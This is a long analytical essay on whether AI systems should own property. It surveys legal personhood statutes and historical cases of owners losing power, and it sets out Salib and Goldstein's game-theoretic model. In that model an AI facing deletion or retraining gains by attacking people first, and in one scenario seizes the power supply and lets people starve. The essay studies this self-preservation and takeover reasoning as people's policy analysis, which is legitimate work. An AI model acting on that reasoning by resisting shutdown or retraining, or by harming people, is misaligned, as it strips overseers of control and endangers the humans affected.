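Dividing the account equally would give each copy $100 and leave it with a $500 bill, so all of them would be insolvent. It would also help dishonest debtors. An agent that had $100,000 and owed $90,000 could make 999 copies of itself, split the money equally and leave the whole debt with one copy that had only $100. Courts can undo transfers meant to cheat creditors, but here they would have to pursue 999 recipients. Treating all the copies as a single owner would prevent this. But then a copy that had bought nothing could lose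 everything because of copies it couldn't control, and after a year of separate work they might have little in common.

Arbel and colleagues would give the account to a new kind of company, an "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an order without it would not bind the company. The AI in charge could let each copy use the certificate for up to $100, so a thousand copies could spend at most $100,000. A supplier who sold to a copy without permission would have no claim on the account, but could have checked for permission before selling.

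This is a neat solution because nobody has to decide how many agents there are. A judge only has to ask who owns the company and whether an order carried its certificate. Arbel and colleagues also expect AI managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, since companies that shared it carelessly would lose their money and fail. This is a prediction about competition between systems that don't yet exist. A group of agents with a common plan might also benefit from letting one company fail while the others kept the proceeds.

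### Owners who are already not human

An obvious reply is that companies are not human and do not die, yet they have owned property for centuries. Where a rule written for humans would make little sense for a company, lawmakers have often written a separate version.

| Human feature | Rule for people | Rule for companies |
|---|---|---|
| One identity | A bank checks a passport | A bank checks the company's registration and who controls it |
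| Mortality | American copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | An employer's copyright lasts 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first |
| Limited output | People may argue their own cases in federal court | Companies must hire a lawyer |
| Exposure to punishment | Judges can fine or imprison offenders | Judges can fine a company, and imprison managers who broke the law |
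| Persons and things | Nobody can own a person | People can own all of a company's shares |

The copyright row weakens one of the court's points against Thaler. Congress can easily accommodate authors who don't die by setting a fixed copyright term. Companies also show that an entity can own property and also be owned.

Lawmakers have sometimes restricted what undying owners could own. In medieval England, a lord collected money when a tenant died and could take the land back if the tenant had no heir. A monastery never died, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost these payments permanently. Edward I's Statute of Mortmain banned such gifts in 1279, although later kings sold exemptions. For much the same reason, a modern legislature could limit how much land AI systems may hold.

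The comparison is weaker on control, because people run and staff companies. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, and Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires all directors to be human. These people get tired, want salaries and fear prison. They can set up another company, but somebody has to register it and hire staff before it can do any work. A fine on a company eventually costs human shareholders money. If AI systems did all the work and made all the decisions, most of these restraints would disappear. The A-corp would restore some of them, since its owners would still be people.

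### Persons and things

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) starts from the distinction most legal systems make between subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which don't. Wherever lawmakers or courts have ruled, AI systems are objects. A court can hear a case "against" an object, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), but only to decide what rights people have in it. Alexander and colleagues think treating AI systems as objects may be manageable for today's disputes, but they expect contradictory rulings later, when people want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free.

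They also distinguish two kinds of legal person that writers on AI often confuse. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can end them, but it only recognises natural persons, who exist anyway. Parliament could dissolve the company that runs the Leeds couple's pension fund without wronging the company, but it has no such power over the couple themselves. Official recognition of a natural person is called legal identity, and it normally brings rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery.

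Whether an AI system becomes a fictional person or receives legal identity matters to anyone whose savings are in AI companies. As a fictional person, it could own a warehouse and still be owned by people, as companies are now. If it received legal identity, nobody could own it, and its previous owners would lose an asset. Marriage to an AI could also transfer property. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, notes that a spouse can inherit without a will, and argues against letting people marry even a very reliable AI.

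*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) describes two leading theories of legal personhood. The orthodox theory counts as a legal person anything that holds legal rights or duties, and almost anything could hold them. The bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of particular rights and duties, much as Hohfeld treated property. Liebman concludes that the concept has no stable meaning and that political and moral disputes determine who counts as a person. This supports the argument that legal rules are contingent, but leaves open who will have the political power to decide them.

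### What American states have decided

Several American states have begun to decide in advance whether AI can be a legal person. In 2022 Idaho became the first to deny personhood to AI by statute, along with animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. According to Liebman, the sponsor had warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and a brothel staffed by robots. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) expressly leaves the status of existing companies unchanged.

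Utah followed with Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), which forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. It defines personhood to include the rights and duties of companies as well as those of people, so on its face it rules out both kinds that Alexander and colleagues describe. Even if another state let an AI system own a house and collect rent, a Utah court apparently couldn't treat the system as the landlord. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, challenged the law in court in January 2025, arguing that the legislature had unconstitutionally dictated legal conclusions to judges. The case was still pending in June 2026.

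Tennessee joined them in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in its code, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) reports that the sponsors cited robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots on election ballots. North Dakota often appears on lists of such states, but Liebman points out that its 2023 law only defines "person" for reading other statutes. The original bill would have denied personhood to both AI and corporations, but legislators removed that provision.

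Ohio's bill goes furthest. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and forbid them to own land, patents, bank accounts or digital assets, to marry, or to manage a company. The ban on managing companies closes a gap in Idaho's law, which denies AI legal personhood but doesn't stop an AI from running a company, which is itself a legal person. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. Oklahoma's House passed a similar ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March. Its sponsor said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports. But Oklahoma enacted few AI measures that year, one of which was a law on AI in schools, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In Missouri, the White House pressured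 a senator over a bill that would deny AI personhood and ban harmful deepfakes, as The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* reports.

These laws are ordinary statutes that a later legislature could repeal, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far in saying that they close the question permanently. It suggests making them expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. How well such bans would protect human owners is a separate question. Salib and Goldstein think letting AI systems own property would make people safer.

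### When people stopped being property

Lawmakers have before given a whole class of people who were legally property the right to own it. In 1833 the British Parliament passed an Act to abolish slavery in most of the empire. The Act set aside £20 million for the slaveholders, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. It covered roughly 800,000 enslaved people, so the payment averaged £25 per person, a little under half their estimated market price. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

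The United States freed about four million people, whose owners had valued them at around $3 billion in 1860. Congress paid owners in Washington, D.C., up to $300 for each of the roughly 3,000 people it freed there in 1862. Slaveholders elsewhere in the country got nothing, although their titles had been as valid in law as those of British slaveholders. Most American slaveholders had just lost the Civil War, whereas the British ones had allies in Parliament.

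Property survived as an institution in both countries, but the rules about what anyone could own changed completely, and whether owners kept their holdings depended on who had political power at the time. If the Leeds couple's fund held shares in companies whose main assets were AI systems, a law freeing those systems could wipe out much of the couple's pension. They could expect compensation only if they, or people like them, still had some influence over the legislature.

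Gaining the legal right to own property did not give freed people much property. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave them the same right as white citizens to buy, sell, inherit and hold property, a year after Mississippi had tried to stop them from renting farmland. About 40,000 people had settled on coastal land that the Union general William Sherman set aside for them in 1865, but President Andrew Johnson soon returned most of it to its former owners.

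The moral comparison with slavery is seriously limited because nobody knows whether any AI system could be wronged by being treated as property. Enslaved people were always persons, so the laws that called them property were wrong from the start, and paying their owners compensated the people who had wronged them. The Regulatory Review reports a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. If they never do, freeing them would correct no injustice, and taking the couple's shares would be much harder to defend. If some do, the couple might have no better claim to own them than a slaveholder had.

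Freeing AI systems would also differ from freeing enslaved people in practical ways. Emancipation didn't change how many people there were, and each freed person still had one person's needs and could do one person's work, whereas freed AI systems could multiply overnight and outproduce everyone else. Their makers could also design them to want owners or to want freedom, so their wishes would be poor evidence of what they were owed.

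Compensation would be harder to arrange as well. Britain borrowed £15 million of the £20 million it paid slave owners, and taxpayers repaid the debt over generations. If AI systems did nearly all the work, a government that freed them would have little else to tax, so the machines would have to compensate their former owners. France imposed similar terms on Haiti, where enslaved people had freed themselves by revolution. In 1825 it sent warships and demanded 150 million francs for the former colonists, and Haitians were still paying off the resulting loans in the 1940s. A government could collect such a debt from freed machines only if it could still overpower them.

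## What happened to owners when power passed to others?

After transformative AI arrives, people who live off income from their property could be in the same position as American slaveholders, with much to lose and few allies in the legislature.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers how AI might impoverish most people. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies, and gives the fate of Japan's samurai as a less extreme example. He worries more about the few people who control AI than about AI systems acting for themselves, but ordinary owners would be equally weak in either case.

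The samurai lived under the same government as the people who took their income, while most colonised peoples shared no legal system with the colonists. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that owners are much safer if they already share a legal system with the stronger side.

### The samurai bonds

Samurai were the hereditary warriors who governed Japan until the Meiji Restoration of 1868. About one in twenty Japanese people belonged to a samurai family, and most of these families lived on a stipend from their lord, usually in rice, that passed from father to son. After the Restoration, a new central government abolished the lords' domains and took over the stipends. It began conscripting commoners in 1873, so it no longer needed a warrior class, but stipends still took between a quarter and a third of its spending, according to Basco and Tang's *The Samurai Bond*.

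The government first offered to buy out the stipends, and about a third of those eligible accepted. In 1876 it made the buyout compulsory for everyone else and issued bonds worth 173.9 million yen. The terms were hardest on the rich, as these examples for hereditary stipends show.

| Yearly stipend (yen) | Bonds received (yen) | Interest rate | Yearly interest (yen) | Share of old income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
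| 20 | 280 | 7% | 19.60 | 98% |
| 120 | 1,320 | 6% | 79.20 | 66% |
| 1,200 | 9,000 | 5% | 450 | 37.5% |
| 80,000 | 400,000 | 5% | 20,000 | 25% |

The smallest stipends kept nearly all their value on this scale, though many domains had already cut them after 1868. About 260,000 people received the 7 per cent bonds, with an average holding of roughly 415 yen. The interest on that was 29 yen a year, perhaps a third of what a labourer in Tokyo earned. It stopped when the government repaid the bonds, which it had finished doing by 1906.

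Samurai in Kagoshima, in the far south-west, did better. They got nine-tenths of a special bond issue that paid 10 per cent interest (Basco and Tang's table gives 1 per cent, apparently by mistake). The official reason was that people in Kagoshima had been free to buy and sell stipends, which made stipends there more like ordinary property. It probably also helped that Kagoshima's samurai were the most dangerous in the country. They rebelled in 1877 anyway, and a largely conscript army defeated them in about eight months.

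The government printed much of the money to pay for that war, and the price of rice in Tokyo roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880. Because the bonds were in yen, they lost value that stipends in rice would have kept. In 1877, 29 yen bought more than five koku of rice (one koku, about 150 kilograms, could feed a person for a year). By 1880 it bought fewer than three. Prices fell after 1881, so samurai who had kept their bonds recovered most of their purchasing power, but many had already sold theirs.

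Some samurai did well because the new government, led mostly by lower-ranking samurai, had a use for them. According to *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, a study of the old elite in Meiji Japan, the government's leaders expected that bringing back people with financial or administrative skills would keep the country stable, because the opposition would be much weaker without them. Other samurai put their bonds into banking. Japan had 6 national banks in 1876 and 153 three years later, and samurai and nobles supplied 76 per cent of their capital. But only about a quarter of the bonds, by value, went into these banks, and much of that belonged to former lords who were still rich on a quarter of their old income.

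The Leeds couple's pension comes from company shares, which usually hold their value better than bonds during inflation. A universal basic income would be much more like a samurai stipend, and a government short of money would be tempted to cut it.

### Landowners in industrial Britain

In 1870 a few thousand families owned most of the land in Britain. Their legal claims to the land remained valid over the next century, but they lost their dominance of the economy and politics. Beren Millidge uses their example to argue that people could own all the capital when advanced AI arrives and still lose control of the economy. Landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's wealth and firm control of Parliament, but factory owners and railway builders overtook them.

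Millidge thinks that buying a share of everything new, as landowners could in theory have done, is much harder than it sounds, because many of the best new businesses fund their growth from their own profits and never need outside investors. He also doubts that shareholders can control managers who know far more about the business, and he expects this problem to get worse when the managers are AI systems.

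The dates fit his account only loosely. Britain's Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and for more than a century it made many landowners richer because they owned the coal under their fields and the land that towns were spreading over. The Duke of Bridgewater paid for one of the first industrial canals. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of the richest people in Britain until about 1880. Their losses after that came mainly from cheap imported grain. The price of wheat fell from about 57 shillings a quarter in 1877 to 23 shillings in 1894, and farmland eventually lost almost two-thirds of its value.

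In *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), David Cannadine dates the aristocracy's economic decline from this depression. Bond and Morton (2022), in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, tested the usual account against probate records, which value what people leave at death. *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* (2023) continues this work with figures for 3,074 hereditary peers. Their average wealth held up through the depression and fell only among those who inherited their titles after about 1920. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled from 20 to 40 per cent in 1920 and later reached 80 per cent. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that average wealth fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million, in today's money.

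Other rich people lost ground too. The richest 1 per cent of Britons owned about 70 per cent of the country's wealth around 1900 and less than 20 per cent in the early 1980s. Peers remained much richer on average than the rest of that 1 per cent, and in every decade the typical peer died a millionaire in 2018 money. However, probate figures are weak evidence about land. They leave out trusts, and the ones used here also leave out estates tied up in family settlements. Many great families held their land that way, so a duke could have lost a fortune on his farms without much effect on the figures.

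Millidge is right that owners can fall a long way behind while keeping their titles, and he accepts that they may live very well in the meantime, as most peers did. But competition from new industries seems to explain less of the fall than he supposes. Peers' wealth fell most clearly after Parliament taxed it heavily, and by then landowners no longer controlled Parliament. Millions of men had gained the vote in 1867 and 1884, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block taxes. In Ireland, where tenants had organised mass resistance, landlords had to accept rents set by a court from 1881, and most later sold their land to their tenants with government help. In both countries, landowners lost much of their wealth after they had lost political power.

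British peers also had ways to adapt that people overtaken by AI may not have. They sat on company boards and married heiresses, and many manufacturers wanted country houses and titles of their own. AI systems might not want to join the people they had overtaken.

### Families that stayed near the top

Some families have kept an advantage through far greater upheavals. Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti, economists at the Bank of Italy, compared a 1427 tax census of Florence with tax records from 2011, matching people by surname. They found that people whose surname ranked at the 90th percentile for earnings in 1427 earned about 5 per cent more in 2011 than people whose surname ranked at the 10th. The same comparison for wealth gives a difference of more than 10 per cent. Between those dates, Florence was a republic, a Medici duchy, part of Napoleon's empire and a city under fascism.

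It is remarkable that any advantage lasted six centuries, but 5 per cent is small. Sharing a surname doesn't prove descent, and the comparison leaves out families that died out or moved away. It also measures people's place in society rather than their title to particular things, so it doesn't show whether a banker's descendants kept the family palace. Barone and Mocetti found that some surnames were still unusually common in the professions their bearers had practised in 1427, which suggests that families passed on skills and connections as well as property.

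China shows more clearly that a family can keep its advantage after losing its property. The Communists took the landlords' fields around 1950. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that grandchildren of the old elite earn about 16 per cent more than other people and have had more schooling. Their families could recover because education and hard work still paid, which may not be true after transformative AI.

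### What conquerors left alone

People who worry about AI often point out that technologically advanced societies have seized land from weaker ones. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Filan, Assadi replied that conquerors seldom took everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because that made Mexico easier to govern. In north China, an adviser persuaded the Mongols to tax the farmers instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. Assadi thinks total expropriation is most likely when a society suddenly encounters a separate, far stronger one, and that even then it often costs the conqueror more than it brings in.

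He is right that the British did not take everything in India. In 1947 more than 500 princes still ruled about two-fifths of the territory. But the British had annexed several states in the 1840s and 1850s, often by refusing to let a ruler's adopted son succeed him, and officials in Bombay had confiscated thousands of estates whose owners couldn't prove their title. Some of those who lost land or power, including the Rani of Jhansi, joined the great revolt of 1857. The next year the governor-general, Lord Canning, declared nearly all the land in the province of Awadh confiscated, then returned most of it to landlords who submitted. After that the British treated the princes as useful allies and largely stopped annexing their states.

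The rulers of Hyderabad, whom Assadi mentions, lost their state to independent India in 1948. India's constitution then guaranteed the former princes a yearly payment. The Supreme Court upheld their rights in 1970, but the next year Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments.

How princes and nobles fared is also a poor guide to what happened to everyone else. In Bengal in 1793, the British recognised the men who collected land tax as owners of the land and left the farmers as their tenants. In Mexico, a few Aztec nobles got Spanish titles while most of the population died in epidemics or had to work for Spanish masters.

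### The Cherokee in court

Assadi accepts that the United States took far more from American Indians than most conquerors took, but thinks it would have gained by taking less. He says Thomas Jefferson wanted the tribes to adopt modern farming, which needed much less land, and give up the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". In his account, this was working well with the Cherokee until Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, broke the government's promises. Assadi blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that other tribes then stopped trusting American offers, which made later wars more expensive.

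Jefferson's policy was harsher than this, and closer to Jackson's. Cherokee women had been growing maize for centuries. In 1802 Jefferson's administration promised Georgia it would buy the Indians' land there as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. In a private letter the next year, he hoped influential Indians would run up debts at government trading posts and pay them off with land. Assadi told Filan he was no expert on this history.

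The Supreme Court had already weakened every tribe's title in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). Two white parties claimed land in the Midwest. One traced its claim to a purchase from the Illinois and Piankeshaw peoples, the other to a purchase from the federal government. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for the government's buyer. He held that Indians could live on their land but could sell it only to the government, and explained that "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny". No Indian took part in the case. The rule also lowered the price tribes could expect, much as the Leeds couple would get less for their house if only the city council could buy it.

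By 1828 the Cherokee had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper, and some owned plantations and slaves. Georgia declared that its laws applied on their land, barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in most cases, and gave the land to white Georgians by lottery. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. The act let the president negotiate the tribes' removal to the West.

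The Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Jackson wrote that the decision "has fell still born", and Georgia went on distributing the land. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without authority from their government, signed a treaty that gave up the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. More than 15,000 people signed a petition against it, but the Senate approved it with the minimum number of votes required. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokees to leave. A common estimate is that 4,000 died in the camps or on the journey.

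The Cherokee lost their land despite having treaties, good lawyers and a favorable ruling from the US Supreme Court. They couldn't vote, had no hope of winning a war, and lived on land that cotton planters and gold miners wanted. They are a difficult case for the view that a shared legal system will protect the weaker side.

Whether removal was irrational depends on whose costs and gains count. The historian Claudio Saunt estimated in *Unworthy Republic* (2020) that the federal government spent about $75 million on expelling Indians in this period and made slightly more from selling their land. The return was poor partly because of a long war against the Seminole in Florida. But the planters, speculators and lottery winners who ended up with the land didn't have to pay for the soldiers. Taking property can be very profitable for the people who demand it even when their country gains almost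 nothing.

Filan also concluded from the case that property rights are hard to restore once somebody has broken them. He imagined many AI systems, each with perhaps a 0.5 per cent chance of taking something from humans. If they decided independently, 139 of them would be enough to make at least one theft more likely than not, and after a theft the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AI systems might police one another, as the United States should have policed its settlers.

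### Losing land by owning it

Half a century later, Congress took most of the Indians' remaining land by making them private owners. A reservation usually belonged to the tribe as a whole. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide it into plots, normally 160 acres for the head of a family and 80 for a single adult. The government would hold these plots in trust for 25 years, and it could buy the remaining land and open it to settlers. If 500 families lived on a reservation of 300,000 acres, they would receive 80,000 acres between them and the other 220,000 would be "surplus".

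American Indian landholdings fell by 65 per cent, from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended its policy of dividing reservations into family plots. About 60 million acres were lost as "surplus" land left over after the division. Much of the rest was lost after families received full title to their plots, because they could then sell or mortgage the land, and counties could seize it for unpaid taxes. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, objected that a treaty required three-quarters of the tribe's men to approve any sale, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could break the treaty.

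Many supporters of the Dawes Act sincerely believed that private property would make Indians prosperous. But for families who were short of cash and new to American land law, individual plots were much easier to lose than land the tribe held in common. Legal title did not protect them from a bad bargain. The Leeds couple could have the same problem if the buyer for their house were an AI system that understood the contract and the land's future value far better than they did.

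### Tasmania

Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything left the takers better off. The British landed there in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island. In the 1820s the number of colonists rose from several thousand to more than 20,000, and they turned the best hunting grounds into sheep pasture. Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists in the war that followed. Nicholas Clements suggests in *The Black War* (2014) that colonists killed perhaps three times as many Aboriginal people, out of a far smaller population. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the Aboriginal people out. The operation cost about half the colony's annual budget and captured two people.

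Most of the surviving Tasmanians came in from the bush after talks with George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher who travelled there with Aboriginal guides. These talks contradict Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that they stopped fighting on agreed terms rather than simply surrendering. The government sent about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where most died, many of lung disease. In 1846 some of the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria and reminded her of the agreement, but they had no way to make the government keep it.

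Assadi also wrongly compares the Tasmanians to humans of half a million years ago. They were modern humans with simpler tools than their mainland neighbours. He calls them basically extinct, but thousands of people now identify as Aboriginal Tasmanians, and the state returned several pieces of land to their community in 1995.

His broader point about Tasmania is sound. The Tasmanians shared no legal system with the colonists, who were far stronger and took all their land without paying for it. The colonists also had little use for them as workers, because Britain supplied convicts. But the case doesn't fit his emphasis on sudden contact very well, because the worst of the war came two decades after the landing, when the colonists wanted the land for sheep.

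### Comparing the cases

| Owners | Shared legal system | Use to the new power | Speed of the change | Capacity to resist | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai | Yes | Some, as officials and investors | 8 years | One serious revolt, which failed | Between 25 and 98 per cent of income on the standard scale, before inflation |
| British peers | Yes, and they had helped to write its laws | Some, as directors and investors | Several decades | Strong at first, then weaker | Their titles and much of their wealth |
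| Indian princes under the British | Partly, through treaties | High, as local rulers | About a century | Considerable | Many kept their states, others lost them |
| Cherokee | Partly, through treaties and courts | Little | About 10 years | Little | $5 million and land in the West |
| Tribes under the Dawes Act | Yes, but Congress could override their treaties | Little | 47 years | Very little | About a third of their land |
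| Tasmanians | No | Little | About 30 years | Enough to be costly for a few years | Nothing |

Owners who shared a legal system with the new power usually got something for what they lost. How much they got seems to have depended more on whether the new power needed or feared them than on the strength of their legal claims. The British gave land back in Awadh because they needed the landlords and had just fought a revolt there. The Cherokee had stronger legal arguments than most of those landlords but much less to bargain with. The effects of law and bargaining power are hard to separate, though, because courts are more likely to treat a group well when it is useful to the rulers.

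The speed of change mattered less consistently. The samurai lost their position within eight years but still received bonds. The tribes under the Dawes Act had 47 years, but the slow pace gave them little protection because they had hardly any political power.

If AI advances gradually, people would begin in roughly the position of the British peers, with votes, working courts and skills that companies still wanted. They might lose much of their share of wealth through competition and taxes but still live comfortably. But the peers never became completely useless, and transformative AI could eventually make nearly everyone so. People might then be closer to the Cherokee in 1830, with good legal claims and land that someone stronger wanted, but little to offer in return. Assadi thinks the long period of sharing one legal system with AI systems would still protect people, because the AI systems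 would by then rely on the same property rules among themselves.

If advanced AI arrived suddenly, people would be about as unnecessary and defenceless as the Tasmanians were. AI systems would start out inside human companies and under human courts, whereas the colonists brought their own laws, but this difference might not protect people for long. Assadi told Filan that property rights would offer little protection against a single AI system, or a well-coordinated group, that very quickly outgrew the rest of the economy, because it wouldn't depend on anyone else. Assadi put the chance of a disaster such as human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10 per cent even if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

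Those figures are guesses, and the historical cases can't make them much more certain. Assadi, Millidge and Carvalho chose examples relevant to their own arguments, and nobody has a complete list of societies in which power passed away from owners. Peoples that conquerors completely destroyed may have left no record. The result also depends on how one counts. Counting each Indian princely state separately gives more than 500 survivors to set against Tasmania, but counting each dispossessed people in Australia and the Americas adds hundreds of cases in which owners lost their property.

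The new rulers in all these cases were human and had a limited number of soldiers and officials, so they often needed some of the people they had defeated to collect taxes or keep order. Canning returned the land in Awadh because he couldn't easily hold the province without its landlords. A government with enough capable machines might not have needed them.

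## Would AI systems have their own reasons to respect human property?

Conquerors often let people keep some of their property because they needed those people as officials or feared a revolt. Sufficiently capable AI systems would have neither reason, so human owners would depend on them having reasons of their own. In 2026, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argued that AI systems could gain more by trading with people than by robbing them. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argued the same year that AI systems would have reason to spare even people with nothing to sell. In both arguments, people first give AI systems property of their own.

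### Why present law encourages a fight

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead and have at least some goals their makers don't share. Under current law, such a system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the law allows this. If the old system resisted, the police and perhaps the army would side with the company. The system could protect its goals by disabling people before they switched it off, and people who foresaw this would want to act first. The company would get most of the benefit of replacing the system, but everyone else would share the risk that it fought back.

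In the model, an attack is an attempt to permanently end the other side's power. Switching off or retraining an AI system counts as an attack by people. The payoffs are as follows.

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI does better by attacking, whatever people do. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if people leave it alone, and 1,000 instead of nothing if they attack. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threats of punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

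Salib and Goldstein model humanity as one player and AI as another, and they assume that each side gains by striking first. If each side could still do terrible damage after being attacked, as nuclear powers can, attacking would look much less attractive. They accept that other games might fit the situation, but chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### A right not to be deleted

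Salib and Goldstein think that forbidding companies to delete AI systems or change their goals without consent would probably fail as a remedy. A company could still make the system work all day for the company's benefit, or give nearly all its computers to a more obedient successor. In their model, an AI that puts up with this treatment gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI obeys because fighting back would bring it only 1,000, and people go on exploiting it because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000.

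That peace is better for both sides than war, but in this model it lasts only while people treat the AI badly. If they let the AI pursue its own goals, it would get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by staying peaceful.

The peace also depends on the exact payoffs. The new law transfers some amount, t, from people to the AI. The AI will obey only if t is more than 1,000, and people will prefer exploiting it only if they keep more than 3,000. If an unopposed attack is worth 5,000, any t between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. If it is worth 3,999, no amount does, because giving the AI even 1,000 leaves people with 2,999. Nobody could measure the real payoffs precisely enough to know which case applied.

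Even with the right numbers, the AI would have to believe that people would keep the law in place. Each right of this kind requires people to give something up, so they would always be tempted to repeal it. If people expected AI systems to become much stronger, they might also prefer to attack while they could still win.

### Trade instead of war

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time and use that time for its own goals. Today its owner could take the proceeds.

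They explain the value of contracts with the example of a single sale. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if the sale goes through and 1 if it doesn't. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller who takes the money without delivering gets 5 and leaves the buyer with nothing. Since each side expects the other to cheat, they don't trade. A court that awards damages can reduce the payoff for cheating to 2, and then both sides do best by keeping their word.

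No court could enforce AI systems' promise not to overthrow humanity, because no court would be left if they broke it. But courts can enforce thousands of small contracts, and a war would end all future trade. If each trade earns each side 3, then after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade becomes the best strategy for both.

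Their calculation leaves out discounting, which means giving less weight to gains that come later. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required, but sometimes no number of trades is enough. If each trade counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, an endless series of trades worth 3 each adds up to only 60, far less than an attack worth 5,000. The argument still holds if trades are frequent enough. If the same discount applied once a year instead of after every trade, 84 trades a year would be worth 5,040 in total.

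Even with trade, the two sides could also go to war by mistake. Suppose lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side. An AI that is sure people will attack still does better by attacking them, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. With these payoffs, it should keep the peace only if it thinks people are at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If peace is worth 10,000, that threshold drops to about 17 per cent. Rights to trade could therefore make peace much easier to reach, but only if the AI also had some reason to trust people.

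Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between human groups. Saumitra Jha found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded with each other for centuries had less religious conflict later. In an experiment he ran with Moses Shayo, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace talks. But trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, each side could offer something the other wanted.

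### What people could still sell

Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails once people have nothing to offer. An AI might buy land and other resources from people for a while, but it would have no reason to keep trading after it had bought what it wanted. They think people will be safe in the long run only if human work stays valuable to AI systems.

They think this is possible even if AI systems become better than people at everything. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires the accountant. Economists say that the accountant has a comparative advantage in tax returns.

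AI systems can copy themselves, so they wouldn't be short of time, but they might be short of computer chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It might hire people to maintain its computers so that it could use every chip for mathematics. People don't need chips to live, so it could pay them in things it had plenty of.

If electricity were scarce instead, this would no longer work. People need energy to grow food and heat their homes, and the AI could get more work out of the same energy than they could. Salib and Goldstein say that the AI would do best to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage ensures that some exchange can benefit both sides when each controls its own resources, but not that a person's work is worth as much to the AI as the electricity that keeps the person alive.

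The Leeds couple don't work. They would be safe in this model only because an attack on them would count as an attack on all of humanity, including the people who still had useful jobs. An AI that could rob pensioners without upsetting the workers it employed would have no such reason to spare them.

### AI systems that own themselves

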